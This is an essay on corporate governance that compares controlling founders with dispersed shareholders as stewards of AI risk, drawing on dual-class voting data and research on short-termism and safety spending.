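# Whether a controlling founder is a better steward of AI risk than dispersed investors

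## Who holds the votes at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, differ in who controls shareholder votes. Some have a controlling founder, meaning one founder, or a few voting together, who can outvote all the other shareholders, usually while owning a minority of the company. Others have dispersed investors, meaning many shareholders, none of whom has enough votes to decide alone. People disagree about which is the better steward of AI risk, especially catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, economic collapse or loss of human control.

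Suppose a company has a new model ready to sell, but its safety team has seen behavior in testing that it does not understand and wants six more months. The delay would cost revenue, and a rival might use the time to win the company's customers. Such a delay is an example of costly caution, a step that lowers the risk of serious harm and costs the company money. One side holds that a founder whom nobody can fire is free to accept the delay, while a manager who answers to the stock market is not. The other side replies that the same founder is just as free to refuse it, and that nobody could then do much about it.

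### Shares, votes and the wedge

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on part of the company's value. Shareholders seldom vote on business decisions, and they would not vote on the release of a model. They elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive to run the company. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that if enough directors think the chief executive is failing, "that CEO is let go." So the chief executive would normally decide on the six months, and the board could overrule that decision. Shareholders' votes matter because whoever can elect the directors determines whether a chief executive keeps the job after an expensive decision.

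Traditionally, each share carries one vote. Companies with dual-class shares instead issue two or more kinds of stock with different numbers of votes per share, and founders usually keep the kind with more votes. According to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), supporters want to shield founders with a vision from short-term market pressure, while critics think the practice weakens accountability.

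If a founder holds 150 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes each, and outside investors hold the other 850, with one vote each, the founder has 1,500 of 2,350 votes, or 64%, on 15% of the equity. The gap between the two percentages, here 49 points, is called the wedge. A founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company in ten-vote stock, while everyone else owns one-vote stock, has 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. This is a majority when *e* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the company can also issue stock with no votes, there is no minimum stake, because it can issue any amount of that stock without reducing the founder's share of the votes. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in October 2026 that it would add a non-voting class the next year.

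The wedge bears on risk because it separates the person who decides from most of the money at stake. The founder in the example who grants the six months pays 15 cents of every dollar that the delay costs the company, and the outside investors pay the other 85. That makes caution cheap for a founder who wants it. It also makes the company's losses from recklessness cheap. (Cheap is relative, of course: 15% of a very large company may be nearly everything the founder owns.)

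### Managers and controllers who answer to nobody

Worry about dispersed ownership goes back at least to 1932, when the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The book described large American companies whose stock had spread across so many owners that none of them could direct the managers. This is partly because small owners gain little from monitoring managers. An investor who owns 0.01% of a company and spends $100,000 finding out whether its managers are doing a bad job collects 0.01% of any resulting improvement, so the effort pays only if it adds more than $1 billion to the company's value. Most small owners therefore do nothing or sell. In practice, the managers may then answer only to a board that they helped to choose.

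Big fund managers have combined many small holdings, so ownership is now less dispersed. Vanguard and BlackRock each owned more than 7% of Nvidia in 2026, about twice Huang's stake. They still need other shareholders' support to change anything.

A controlling founder solves part of the Berle and Means problem, because the founder has both a reason to watch the managers and the power to replace them. But nobody can replace the founder. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, a review of two decades of research, set out the usual complaint. Chief executives may be hard to remove, and controllers may pursue private benefits of control, which they gain from power itself and do not share with other owners. Activist hedge funds, which push for change by contesting board seats, have little leverage, because the founder writes the dual-class structure into the company's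 charter before listing and nobody can undo it without the founder's consent.

Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 illustrates how much power its other shareholders have. A shareholder proposal challenging the dual-class structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*. The board had opposed it in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document sent to shareholders before the vote, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds 60.8% of all votes. If he cast all of them against the proposal, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favor.

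"Nobody" is a slight exaggeration in both cases, because directors and controllers have legal duties, employees can quit, and governments can regulate. The complaint is about the owners, who are supposed to be the ordinary check on how a company behaves.

### Votes, equity and removal rights at eight companies

Elon Musk's figure in the table below needs the most explanation, because the press has printed several. His rocket company SpaceX has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. Semafor's figure of 85% of the votes dates from before SpaceX listed in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale of new shares at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the underwriting banks took up their option on extra stock. The final prospectus has the same two numbers, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC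 EDGAR*. SpaceX later announced that the banks had taken up the option in full, so 82.3% is the right figure. Adams and Ferreira put his equity at about 42%.

Meta does not report Zuckerberg's overall stake, but its share counts imply about 13.5%. The voting figures for Alphabet, Google's parent, come from its *2026 Proxy Statement*. The ownership table there omits non-voting stock, so we take the founders' equity, about 11%, from a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

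Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 (Vonk 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. According to the October filing, its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits, and each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders' ordinary shares would together make up roughly a tenth of it.

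The OpenAI figures are less certain. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), and the ownership split here comes from a secondary account, *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon each have a single class of common stock with one vote per share.

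| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' equity | Who can remove the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | About 13.5% | Zuckerberg, who can elect every director; all stand each year |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Musk, 82.3% | About 42% | Musk, who can elect every director |
| Alphabet | Larry Page, 27.4%; Sergey Brin, 25.3% | About 11% together | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
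| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% together | About 10% together | A trust elects most directors; the founders' share decides the other seats |
| OpenAI | No founder majority | Main holders are the OpenAI Foundation (26%) and Microsoft (27%) | The Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints the board |
| Microsoft | No large founder stake | No large founder stake | The board, which shareholders elect each year |
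| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, under 10% | Under 10% | The board, which shareholders elect each year |
| Nvidia | Huang, 3.58% (March 2026) | 3.58% | The board, at any time and for any reason |

Meta and SpaceX are the clear cases of founder control. SpaceX states in its filing that it will rely on Nasdaq's exemptions for a "controlled company", which excuse it from rules such as the one requiring a majority of independent directors. Alphabet is a clear case only while its two founders agree, and neither of them runs it. Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive, holds well under 1% of the votes. A safety team at Google that wanted a six-month delay would make its request to him rather than to the founders, who sit on the board and can together replace him.

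Anthropic is a hybrid because its founders can settle most shareholder votes but do not choose most of the board. OpenAI hardly fits the dispute between founder control and dispersed ownership, since the OpenAI Foundation, not a founder, controls its board. A critical commentary by Bracy (2026), *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of share would preserve that control even if the Foundation sold its entire 26% stake, leaving a gap between voting control and ownership as wide as any founder's.

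That leaves Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as the companies with dispersed investors, and none of them has frontier models as its main business. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the other two earn most of their money from software, cloud computing and retail. Any comparison of founder control with dispersed ownership in AI therefore relies on a few companies that differ in many other ways.

### How common unequal votes have become

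Unequal voting rights were once unusual among American companies going public. Adams and Ferreira find that the proportion listing with them rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Lichtenberg cites a higher 2025 figure from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose data Adams and Ferreira build on. It is 41% of all listings, and 15 of 31 among technology companies, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The 2025 figures probably differ because Adams and Ferreira leave out shares that traded at $5 or less and companies with an "Up-C" structure, in which a listed corporation sits on top of a partnership and the old partners usually keep voting stock.

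The recent wave consists mostly of founder-led, venture-backed technology companies, a description that also fits AI developers. Investors have accepted it. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that most of them "have thrown out the idea that voting rights are valuable anymore."

In their review, Adams and Ferreira see no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. Their evidence is descriptive, companies choose their own share structures, and an average over thousands of listings reveals little about Zuckerberg or Musk. Still, the finding suggests that holding a majority of the votes does not generally serve to keep one person in office as chief executive.

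### What would count as good stewardship of AI risk

In finance, stewardship means investors' use of votes, meetings and public demands to influence the companies they own. In the dispute over founders, people use the word more broadly to mean the care that whoever controls a company takes to limit the harm it could do. Good stewardship in this broader sense seems to require four conditions, and any one of them can fail without the others.

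The person or group in control has to see the risk. In the six-month case, the safety team's worry must reach whoever decides, in a form they can understand, and they must judge it about right, which includes noticing when it is unfounded. A steward who grants every delay sees the risk no better than one who grants none, and may lose the market to a less careful rival.

Recognizing AI risk helps only if the people who hold the votes also want to reduce it. A founder may think a disaster is quite possible and still prefer to be first, while a fund manager who agrees about the risk may care mainly about next quarter's results.

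The case for founders looks strongest in theory on the ability to bear financial costs, since a founder with a majority of the votes keeps control even if the share price falls. However, a company that depends on raising new capital every few months needs willing investors whoever holds the votes, and a controlling founder has no power over competitors.

The last condition is that somebody can correct a steward who gets any of this wrong. This is where the two arrangements differ most visibly. Adams and Ferreira argue that the protection that lets a founder pursue a correct vision also lets a founder pursue a mistaken one, so there has to be some way to replace a controller whose judgment proves inferior.

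Adams and Ferreira also describe a counterintuitive theory that dual-class shares make it easier to replace whoever controls a company. Suppose a more capable owner wants to buy control. In a company with one vote per share, the buyer must acquire a large block of stock, and the incumbent, who knows more about what that stock is worth, can hold out for a high price. Sometimes the deal collapses. If a small block carries most of the votes, the buyer spends less, the incumbent's private knowledge matters less, and control passes more easily. Adams and Ferreira cite some supporting evidence: a change of control became more likely when insiders cut their equity but kept their votes.

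The mechanism works only if the founder is willing to sell, and the basic version of the theory assumes there are no private benefits of control. That assumption fits badly here because a founder who believes that AI may decide humanity's future, and that other people would handle it worse, may not sell at any price. Correction would then have to come through persuasion, outside directors or the law.

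Dispersed investors can remove a chief executive through the board, which gives them an initial advantage on this condition. But the board could also dismiss a chief executive for granting the six months, and many shareholders would want it to. The power to replace a chief executive lowers the risk only if the people who hold it recognize the danger and want to reduce it.

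## Whether stock-market pressure cuts long-term and safety spending

The case for founder control depends on the claim that dispersed investors punish costly caution, so managers who answer to them avoid it. Many economists doubt this. If six months of extra testing prevents a failure that would have cost more than the delay, the testing makes the company more valuable, and investors who understand this should pay more for its shares. A manager who cares about the share price would then have no reason for short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to improve results the market will soon see. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* adds that traders don't have to wait years to profit from a good project, because the share price rises as soon as the market recognizes the project's value.

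That only works if the market can see what the company is doing. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models what happens when it can't.

### How a cut that fools nobody still happens

Suppose a company would earn about $100 million a year if its manager always did what was best in the long run. Actual profits bounce around, so investors use each year's figure to update their estimate. The manager can raise this year's profit by skipping work that outsiders cannot see, such as part of the testing that a product ought to get, but the company loses more next year than it saves now. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's profit at a bad rate of interest, which gets worse the more the manager borrows. Let the discount rate be 10%, and say that a cut saving $10 million this year costs $14.7 million next year. (The numbers are invented, but they satisfy his equations.)

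1. The manager makes the cut every year. Each year's profit gains from the new cut and pays for the last one, so the company reports 100 + 10 − 14.7 = $95.3 million.
2. Investors expect this. They see $95.3 million, add back $4.7 million, and correctly conclude that the underlying figure is $100 million. The company is $4.7 million a year poorer and has misled nobody.
3. One year the manager does all the testing. The company still has to pay for last year's cut, so it reports 100 − 14.7 = $85.3 million. Investors cannot see the testing, add back the usual $4.7 million, and infer an underlying profit of $90 million. If they take half of the $10 million shortfall to be permanent, they expect $5 million less every year, which at 10% takes $50 million off the value of the company.
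4. The manager owns 1% of the company and will sell a tenth of that at today's price. In the model the company pays out all its profit, so the full testing costs the manager $100,000 of this year's payout and $50,000 on the shares sold. Next year's higher profit is worth about $120,000 today on the shares kept. The manager is $30,000 worse off, and so goes back to cutting.

Everyone would prefer no cuts. But if investors believed the manager had stopped cutting, the manager could profit by secretly starting again, and investors know this. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

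In general, the manager keeps cutting until the last dollar saved this year costs *c′* dollars next year, where

*c′* = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the fraction of the stake that the manager will sell at the current price, and *α* is the weight that investors give to the latest profit when they predict future profits. With *r* and *π* both at 0.1 and *α* at 0.5, *c′* is about 1.83, so the manager skips testing even if it would return 83% within a year. If *π* is zero, *c′* is 1.10, and the manager skips only testing that would return less than the required 10%.

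The fraction *π* can represent other reasons to care about today's price. Stein mentions the chance of a hostile takeover and the need to sell new stock. A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't need to worry about a hostile takeover, but still needs a good price when the company sells new stock. Stein expects more pressure on companies with little spare cash.

Stein expects managers to cut spending on factories and equipment last, because investors can identify it in the accounts. Spending that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary running costs is most at risk. At an AI developer, data centers would be protected, but much of the work of testing and monitoring models probably would not be.

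Pressure over profits should be weaker at young companies, because their current profits reveal little about their future. A money manager told Stein a joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors may be just as patient with an unprofitable AI developer, although they can watch its revenue instead.

The financial economist Michael Jensen, Stein's main opponent, pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, which suggests the market isn't short-sighted. Stein replied that his model predicts this too, because if managers approve only excellent projects, the announcement of one is especially good news.

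### What executives admit and what companies invest

Some spending cuts are hard to find in accounts, so it helps to ask the people who make them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed senior financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20. They asked what a company would do if it seemed likely to miss its profit target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of executives said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research and development (R&D), advertising or maintenance. Some 55% said it might delay a new project, even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change an accounting assumption, which wastes no real money but which auditors can challenge.

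Another question described a company with a 12% cost of capital considering a project that would return 16%. On average, executives put the chance of accepting the project at 80% if the company would still match analysts' profit forecast, and at 59% if it would fall ten cents a share short. The cases were hypothetical, and roughly one in ten executives replied, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Still, executives have reason not to admit wasting shareholders' money, so the true effect could be larger.

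Finance chiefs seem to do this partly because they fear for their jobs. They "are forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs," Rajgopal said in Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. A controlling founder does not face that risk, though the founder's finance chief does.

However, ownership made little difference to the answers Graham and colleagues received. Among companies where insiders held a lot of the stock, 80% would cut discretionary spending, against 79% where insiders held little. Among the 46 private companies the figure was 86%, higher than among listed ones. Private companies were also much more likely to say that hitting targets helped them meet loan conditions (70% against 27%), so lenders may exert some of the pressure that shareholders do elsewhere. Technology companies were the most willing to cut, at 90%. Insiders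 with a large stake may not hold a majority of votes, and 46 companies is a small group, but these answers do not suggest that closely held companies are free from pressure to cut spending.

Data on actual investment, however, suggest that stock-market pressure does cut long-term spending, at least on buildings and equipment. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, over 2002 to 2011. Each year, the private companies increased their fixed assets by 6.8% of total assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. Private companies also increased investment about four times as strongly when sales growth indicated better opportunities. This gap in responsiveness disappeared where share prices did not react to profit news and widened where they reacted strongly.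 A theory of short-termism predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain as private owners simply liking to build.

But the result is hard to apply to the companies in this dispute. Most of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. The largest tenth, which includes Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, responded to opportunities even more strongly than the private companies did. Large private American companies also mostly have fewer than ten shareholders, one of whom usually runs the business. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of owner control with the effect of having no public share price, whereas Meta has both a controlling owner and a public share price.

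The private data had no figures for R&D, which matters more for AI than factories do. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of American corporations. It found that listed and private companies invested about equally in physical capital, but that listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), also followed companies that changed status and found that the share of investment going to R&D rose after a company listed and fell after one went private. Stock markets therefore do not seem to reduce research spending in general.

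Stock-market pressure may still distort long-term spending at the margin. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compared companies that just met analysts' forecasts with those that just missed them, in a panel of about 1,500 listed companies from 1990 to 2018. R&D grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met the forecast. Growth in physical investment did not clearly differ, which fits Stein's idea that managers protect what shows up in the accounts. Another reason is that accounting rules make companies subtract R&D from profit at once but spread the cost of a building over years. Chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies just met the forecast earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave within a year.

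Terry cautions that this comparison shows manipulation rather than the effect of meeting a target. He estimated the total damage using a model of the whole economy fitted to the data. Short-term pressure slowed growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowered people's welfare by about 1%. But it raised the average company's value by about 1%, because in the model managers enjoy running big research programs and would otherwise overspend on them. Owners therefore have a reason to maintain the pressure even though it harms the public.

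The public loses in this model because research benefits people outside the company that pays for it. That assumption is reasonable for most R&D. But research that makes AI more capable and more dangerous might harm outsiders, in which case market pressure that reduced it would benefit the public. The assumption looks right for safety research, since most of the people protected from a catastrophe own no shares in the company. Terry's data do not separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable.

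### Injuries and pollution at companies that just meet forecasts

Spending on workplace safety resembles spending on AI safety in some ways. It costs money now, the benefit is an accident that does not happen, and outsiders have trouble seeing whether a company has skimped. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from the US workplace safety regulator with the employers' profits. As with R&D, the suspicious companies are those that met or barely beat the analysts' forecast, because some of them will have strained to reach it.

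*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), the researchers' own article, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, describes data from 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces. At companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts, about one worker in 24 was hurt in a year, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. After controls for other factors, the difference was 5% to 15%. Busy years that raised both profits and injuries probably don't explain it, because companies that comfortably beat forecasts would then have had the most injuries, and they did not.

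Caskey and Ozel connect the injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. The trade magazine ISHN reported in *Study* that the relation was weaker where workers had unions, where the company held government contracts, and where injuries raised its insurance costs more. In each case, someone other than shareholders can make accidents expensive for the company.

American plants report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. These releases are also about 15% higher in years when the company meets its profit forecast or beats it by two cents a share or less than in years when it misses or comfortably beats it. In 2009, for example, the chipmaker Texas Instruments just met its forecast and released 6.4 extra tons of hydrogen fluoride. Plants normally remove this gas with scrubbers, which they can switch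 off and on. At estimated treatment costs, leaving the extra gas untreated would have added about ten cents a share to pre-tax profit. This does not prove that anyone at the company released more gas in order to meet the forecast.

Companies with good environmental records pollute less on average, but in years when they just meet forecasts, their releases rise more than those of companies with poor records. A plausible explanation is that a good reputation gives a company leeway to pollute more without consequences. AI developers with a reputation for caution might have similar leeway, though nobody has shown that they use it. The increase appears in toxic chemicals, whose releases companies report themselves months later, but not in sulfur dioxide, which the EPA monitors in real time. AI developers also do much of their own testing and reporting.

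Companies that leave the stock market provide a different test. The economists Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw studied workplaces whose owners had sold out to private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after buyouts of listed companies, but did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private. If new managers or new equipment explained the improvement, it should have appeared in both groups, so relief from the stock market is a natural explanation. Injuries fell even though heavy debt would normally be a reason to economize on safety. But the new owners also gained concentrated control, and they usually expect to sell within several years, unlike a founder who means to stay.

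*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, however, finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers also talk about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts are present. This is compatible with what Caskey and Ozel found, because analysts may discourage carelessness in general while their forecasts tempt managers to cut safety spending when earnings are a cent or two short. Together, the findings make it hard to say that less market scrutiny would be safer overall.

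### Roe's objection, and harm that falls on other people

In *Missing the Target* (2022), the Harvard law professor Mark Roe makes perhaps the fullest case that people exaggerate stock-market short-termism. He argues that R&D has been growing relative to the American economy, when it should be shrinking if the market were depriving long-term projects of money. Investors also pay very high prices for technology companies whose profits lie far in the future. If one company neglects a good project to improve its quarterly figures, a rival or a venture-backed start-up can take it up, so the economy may lose little.

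Roe is probably right about R&D in aggregate. Terry's estimate of 0.05 points of growth a year is too small to show up in the national figures that Roe relies on. But the point that rivals can pursue research Google drops does not apply to safety, because they cannot make up for tests that Google failed to run on its own model.

Roe's other argument is more damaging to the case for founders. He says that much of what people blame on short horizons is really harm that companies impose on others. An owner who plans to keep a factory for a century will still pollute if the harm falls on people downwind. Injuries and toxic releases are partly harms of this kind, and a global catastrophe caused by AI would be an extreme case. A founder who cannot lose control may take a longer view of the company's profits than a hired manager does and still spend too little on preventing harm to everyone else.

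### Which way investors push an AI company

None of these studies measures safety spending at AI companies, and it is not obvious whether stock-market pressure makes those companies more or less safe. Investors may want products sooner, which would discourage a six-month delay. They may also want companies to spend less on AI, which could slow the development of dangerous models.

Investors have asked companies to cut long-term spending. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board. He wanted Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capital spending from about $30 billion a year to $25 billion, and limit spending on the virtual worlds it called the metaverse to $5 billion. Two days later Meta forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, with nearly all the growth going to computing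 capacity for AI. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

Zuckerberg could have ignored this, since nobody could outvote him, but Meta announced in November that it would lay off 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff, and in February it lowered the forecast to $30–33 billion. Its advertising business was also doing badly, so the letter may have had little influence on these decisions. Still, share prices evidently matter even to a founder who cannot be fired, perhaps because employees receive much of their pay in stock.

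Later announcements had mixed receptions:

| Date | Meta's forecast of its capital spending | Share price the next day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $34–39 billion for 2023 | Down about 25% |
| February 2023 | Lowered to $30–33 billion for 2023 | Up about 23% |
| April 2024 | Raised to $35–40 billion for 2024 | Down about 11% |
| October 2025 | $70–72 billion for 2025, with a larger increase to follow | Down about 11% |
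| January 2026 | $115–135 billion for 2026 | Up about 10% |

These prices also reflect other news from the same day, such as sales figures, so none of them isolates the reaction to AI spending. The last row does show that investors don't always dislike such spending. Meta had forecast much faster sales growth along with the extra spending. Microsoft had also spent a record amount, but its shares fell by about 10% the same day after growth in its cloud business slowed slightly. Investors seem to accept almost any amount of AI spending as long as they expect revenue to follow.

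Aghion and Stein (2008) note that many companies face a choice between growth and higher profit margins, and that investors' emphasis may shift between the two. An AI company under pressure to raise margins might buy fewer chips, which would slow its models' progress, but it might equally shrink the teams that test them. Gerstner asked Meta for both lower capital spending and fewer staff. Pressure to grow gives a company a reason to release models early.

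Once investors have accepted a large investment, the company has more reason to release models quickly. A company that has bought $60 billion of chips with a useful life of five years loses $1 billion of their value every month, whether or not it has a new model to sell. It can use some of them for older products or rent them out, but the larger the investment, the more expensive a long delay becomes. Investors may therefore slow AI development by resisting a spending plan, but speed up releases after the company has bought the chips. A controlling founder can override the resistance, which is what supporters want when they speak of protecting a founder's vision. Meta's capital spending forecast for 2026 was about four times the annual amount that Altimeter had complained about.

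In the six-month case, investors would see that the new AI model was late but could not easily verify why. As in Stein's model, even investors who would approve of extra testing might sell, because a careful company looks much like one whose AI model does not work from the outside. A founder with a majority of the votes could wait for the share price to recover if the company had enough cash.

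## The argument that founders need protection to pursue their vision

A founder who can wait for the share price to recover can also finish a project that investors would have stopped. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), law professors Goshen and Hamdani consider this the main reason founders want control. Earlier theories mostly assumed that controlling shareholders wanted private benefits, such as excessive pay or favorable deals with their other businesses. Goshen and Hamdani argue that many founders would insist on control even if they meant to share all profits fairly.

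### From a plan nobody can verify to permanent control

Idiosyncratic vision is their term for a founder's plan that the founder believes will pay but cannot prove to investors. It doesn't require an invention. One of their examples is someone who opens a shoe store on a street that already has ten, convinced that she can do better than the others. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The founder cannot show investors everything. Some information would lose its value if competitors learned it, and some of the founder's confidence comes from experience or intuition, which outsiders cannot check.
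2. Even people with the same information can disagree. Suppose a product needs another $100 million. The founder sees a 50% chance that it will bring in $400 million, and investors see a 10% chance. Finishing it is worth $200 million to the founder and $40 million to the investors, and more disclosure may not change either estimate. (These numbers are invented.)
3. Plans take years and run into setbacks. When the founder asks for more time, investors cannot tell a temporary obstacle from a doomed business whose founder is stringing them along. They may reasonably stop a project that an honest founder would have completed.
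4. A contract cannot settle this in advance, because nobody can list every possible setback and a court often could not verify which one had occurred. The decision therefore falls to whoever has control.
5. So the two sides make a trade. The founder gets control that nobody can take away. Investors get their proportional share of whatever the business earns, and the law limits self-dealing, such as making the company overpay for parts from another firm that the founder owns.

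Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford, whose disputes with investors were about delay. The investors who controlled his first company wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and the investors eventually shut the company down. At his second company he again resisted starting production, and the investors replaced him. He insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well, selling the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge this, and say the story shows how much founders value control, not that founders are always right.

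They conclude that unless a controller has a conflict of interest, courts should stay out of the controller's business decisions, even if every other shareholder thinks the controller is "hopelessly wrong."

The founders of AI companies fit this theory only partly. Goshen and Hamdani mainly defend controllers who own a large part of the equity, usually more than half, because that stake reassures the other investors. They rate dual-class companies "high" for the risk of both mismanagement and self-dealing, and they want close scrutiny of controllers who try to separate votes from equity. But they accept that a founder with an exceptional plan might still insist on dual-class shares if the company is too big for one person to own half of it. Frontier AI companies are that big. Still, Musk's 42% stake in SpaceX is much closer to the arrangement they defend than Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake in Meta.

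### Whether caution counts as a vision

Supporters of founder control apply the same reasoning to caution, and sometimes it is sound. Suppose the six-month delay would cost $600 million and prevent an accident that would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The founder puts the chance of the accident at 10%, and investors put it at 2%. On average, the delay saves $1 billion by the founder's estimate, which is more than its cost, but only $200 million by the investors'. The founder cannot prove the higher figure, since the evidence is a safety team's unease about behavior it does not understand. If the founder is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

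Caution of this kind is idiosyncratic vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense. It builds long-run value by preventing expensive accidents and giving customers a reason to trust the product. There is evidence that companies cut safety spending to meet profit forecasts, so some of this caution probably needs protection from the market.

Now suppose the accident would do $10 billion of harm but the company would pay for only $1 billion of it. The delay still costs $600 million, but by the founder's estimate it now saves the company only $100 million. Shareholders therefore lose $500 million on average, even if the founder is right about the risk. The delay may still be worthwhile for society, because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. A founder's decision never to release a profitable model may likewise cost shareholders more than it saves them, with no later revenue to make up for the loss.

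Goshen and Hamdani's theory does not justify this second kind of caution. They assume that founders and investors both want the highest return and disagree only about how to get it. They explicitly leave out benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame or political power, and a founder's satisfaction at having protected strangers seems to belong with these. Investors who accepted the bargain did not agree to pay for it. (At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, one could argue that they did.)

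In practice, though, a founder's protection would not depend on motive. A founder who delays a model to protect strangers is not taking the company's money, so a court that followed Goshen and Hamdani would leave the decision alone. The founder could also say that the delay helped the brand, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. They would find it just as hard to challenge a founder who refused the six-month delay and called speed part of the vision.

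*Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, takes nearly the opposite view of the courts' role. It argues that judges should scrutinize even decisions that seem free of conflict more closely when a controller with a small stake can remove the directors. Such a rule might catch reckless projects that hurt shareholders, but it would also make it harder to defend precautions that only cost the company money.

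### A controller with 5% of the equity

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel are the best-known critics of this kind of protection. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), they accept that reasonable people can disagree about dual-class shares in general, and focus on controllers who own less than 15% of the equity. A hired manager at a company with dispersed investors also owns little, but can be fired. A majority owner cannot be fired, but bears most of the loss from any mistake. A controller with a small stake has neither of these reasons to be careful with other people's money. Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta, and Page and Brin together own less than 15% of Alphabet.

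Suppose a controller owns 25% of a company and can do something that hurts the company but gives the controller a private benefit worth $100 million. The controller bears a quarter of the company's loss, and so gains overall as long as that loss is less than $400 million. If the controller sells down to a 5% stake but keeps control, the limit rises to $2 billion. The controller could then make a net gain of $5 million from an action that loses the company $1.9 billion.

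In general, a controller who owns a fraction *α* of the equity gains from an action that costs the company Δ*V* and brings a private benefit *B* whenever

*α*Δ*V* < *B*, or equivalently Δ*V* < *B*/*α*

The limit rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Controller's equity | Largest company loss the controller would accept for a $100 million private benefit |
|---|---|
| 51% | $196 million |
| 45% | $222 million |
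| 25% | $400 million |
| 13.5% (about Zuckerberg's stake in Meta) | $741 million |
| 5% | $2 billion |

The private benefit does not have to be money. Bebchuk and Kastiel include strategies that improve the controller's legacy or move the world in a direction that the controller favors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) likewise warns of founders whose costly visions increase their personal impact while exposing the company to excessive risk. A founder who would give up $100 million to be the person who built the first superhuman AI would, with 5% of the equity, let the company lose almost $2 billion for it. (Often there would be no loss to accept, because getting there first would also be profitable.)

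But the same arithmetic can make a founder with a larger stake less cautious. Suppose a founder would give up $100 million to avoid endangering strangers, and the delay would cost shareholders a total of $500 million on average. With 5% of the equity, the founder would bear $25 million of that cost and agree to the delay, but with 25%, the founder would bear $125 million and refuse.

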